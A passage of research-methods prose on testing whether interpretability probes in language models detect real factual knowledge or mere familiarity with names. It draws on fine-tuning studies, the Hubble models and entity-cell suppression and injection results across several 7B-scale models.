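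Randomisation guarantees balance only on average. With $n$ names per group, the standardised mean difference of any one cue varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. For 200 names per group this is 0.10, so about a third of cues will exceed the usual limit of 0.1. Sorting the names into matched sets of three, then assigning the groups at random within each set, reduces these chance differences. Better still, the researcher can train three copies of the model and rotate the groups, so that every name is taught in one copy, seen in another and absent from the third. Comparing each name's scores across the copies then cancels the effect of any cue that adds the same amount in all three.

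Teaching some names can also change how the model treats the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li found that giving some people varied biographies made facts about others easier to recall, which could make the fourth group less distinct. Fine-tuning an existing model carries further risks. Zucchet and colleagues found that recall of earlier people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old material only partly helped. *MoRFI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on unknown facts increased false answers in every model tested.

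Training may also change how the model responds to the never-seen names. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a test in which a model rates whether entities are real or fictional. After training on synthetic documents, the gap between its average ratings of real and invented entities fell from 0.938 to 0.620. Its confidence in the real entities hardly changed, so the gap narrowed because it rated invented entities as more real. If the same happened with the never-seen names, the probe would appear to fail. Scoring every name in a copy of the model from before the training would reveal the shift.

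Inserting the texts during the original training avoids most of these problems, and suitable models already exist. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with additions, including biographies of invented people. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The additions made up at most 0.08% of the training text, and the researchers found no loss of general ability.

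A researcher could already use these models to compare taught names with never-seen ones. If a probe's score rose with the number of copies but recall of the facts did not, that would suggest the probe reads familiarity with the name. However, the models have no group of names taught with inconsistent facts, and exact copies may teach the name without making the facts recallable, as with Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies. Wei and colleagues also released models trained on paraphrases, which may be more suitable.

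No published study appears to have tested a recognition probe on randomly taught names, so the three-group experiment remains a proposal. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) is close to such a test. It describes fine-tuning a model on biographies of invented people and using linear probes to predict a person's attributes from the last token of the name. But the model had been trained on all 200 people used for the probes, so the probes could not test recognition.

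Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 real subjects, then applied a probe they had trained beforehand. On average, the model's accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's score rose by 0.18. A knowledge probe's score should rise when the model learns about a subject, but the paragraphs also repeated the subjects' names, and the experiment had no control group that saw the names without the facts.

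The subjects the researchers didn't teach are more informative. For 85 of these, chosen because recall had dropped and the probe's score had not, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers copied the subject's activations from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the later layers, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level on average. The facts were still in the activations, so the probe may have been reading stored knowledge that the model had stopped expressing. Familiarity would also explain the steady scores, since the names were as familiar as before.

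### Intervening on the activations

Even a score that follows recall perfectly could come from a by-product that plays no part in recall. When Galeone and colleagues disabled the 500 neurons in one layer that best distinguished real from invented entities, the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering, as Ferrando and colleagues used it, tests whether a direction affects refusals, not whether it affects recall.

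Yona and colleagues intervened on recall in their April 2026 work on entity cells, their term for single neurons tied to particular entities. They examined 200 popular entities, 48 of them people, in seven models. For each entity, they measured every neuron's activity relative to ordinary prompts, then scored the neuron by squaring its average over prompts about the entity and dividing by its standard deviation. A neuron with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 32, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 8 scores 8. They took the top-scoring neuron as the entity's candidate cell.

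To test whether recall depends on the cell, they multiplied its activity by negative numbers, down to −3, and compared the model's recall with its performance when an unseen name replaced the entity's. A cell passed if recall of its own entity dropped substantially and the model otherwise kept working. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cells for 56 of the 82 places passed, but only those for 26 of the 48 people did.

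In the injection test, the researchers replaced the name with the letter X, set the activations there to the average for all the entities, and switched on one entity's cell. For the question "Who is the spouse of X?", switching on Obama's cell should make the model answer as if X were Obama. On 109 questions that the model could answer from the real name, the first token of a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. With the average activations alone, or with another entity's cell, the figure was 1.8%. The researchers chose the best injection strength for each entity, so 63.3% is probably somewhat too high, but the gap is very large.

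Results in other model families were much weaker:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression | Of these, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. In the newer Qwen3-8B, only 42 entities qualified for the injection test, and switching on their cells had a weaker and less consistent effect. In OLMo, suppressing a cell also damaged recall of the control entity. The other families may spread an entity over many neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. The search also used only two prompts per entity, so some of the chosen cells may be wrong.

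Yona and colleagues measured the models' answers, but both of their tests would also work on a recognition probe's scores. A researcher could suppress Obama's cell and apply the probe in a later layer. If recall and the score both fell, the probe would be reading something that depends on the same mechanism as recall. If recall fell but the score stayed high, the probe would more likely be reading familiarity. Suppressing Trump's cell should not change Obama's score, and suppressing either cell should not change the score of an invented name.

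Injection would be even more useful, because the text contains the same letter X every time, so surface cues can't affect the result. If the probe reads knowledge, its score should rise when an entity's cell is switched on. A better control than switching on another entity's cell, which would make the model recognise somebody else, is an equally strong push to a neuron that isn't any entity's cell. The average activations should also be scored separately, because an average over 200 popular entities may already score high.

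Qwen2.5-7B is the natural model to start with, using the 26 people whose cells passed the suppression test. In Llama or Mistral, switching on a person's cell usually fails to restore the model's recall of facts about them, so a probe score that didn't change would mean little.
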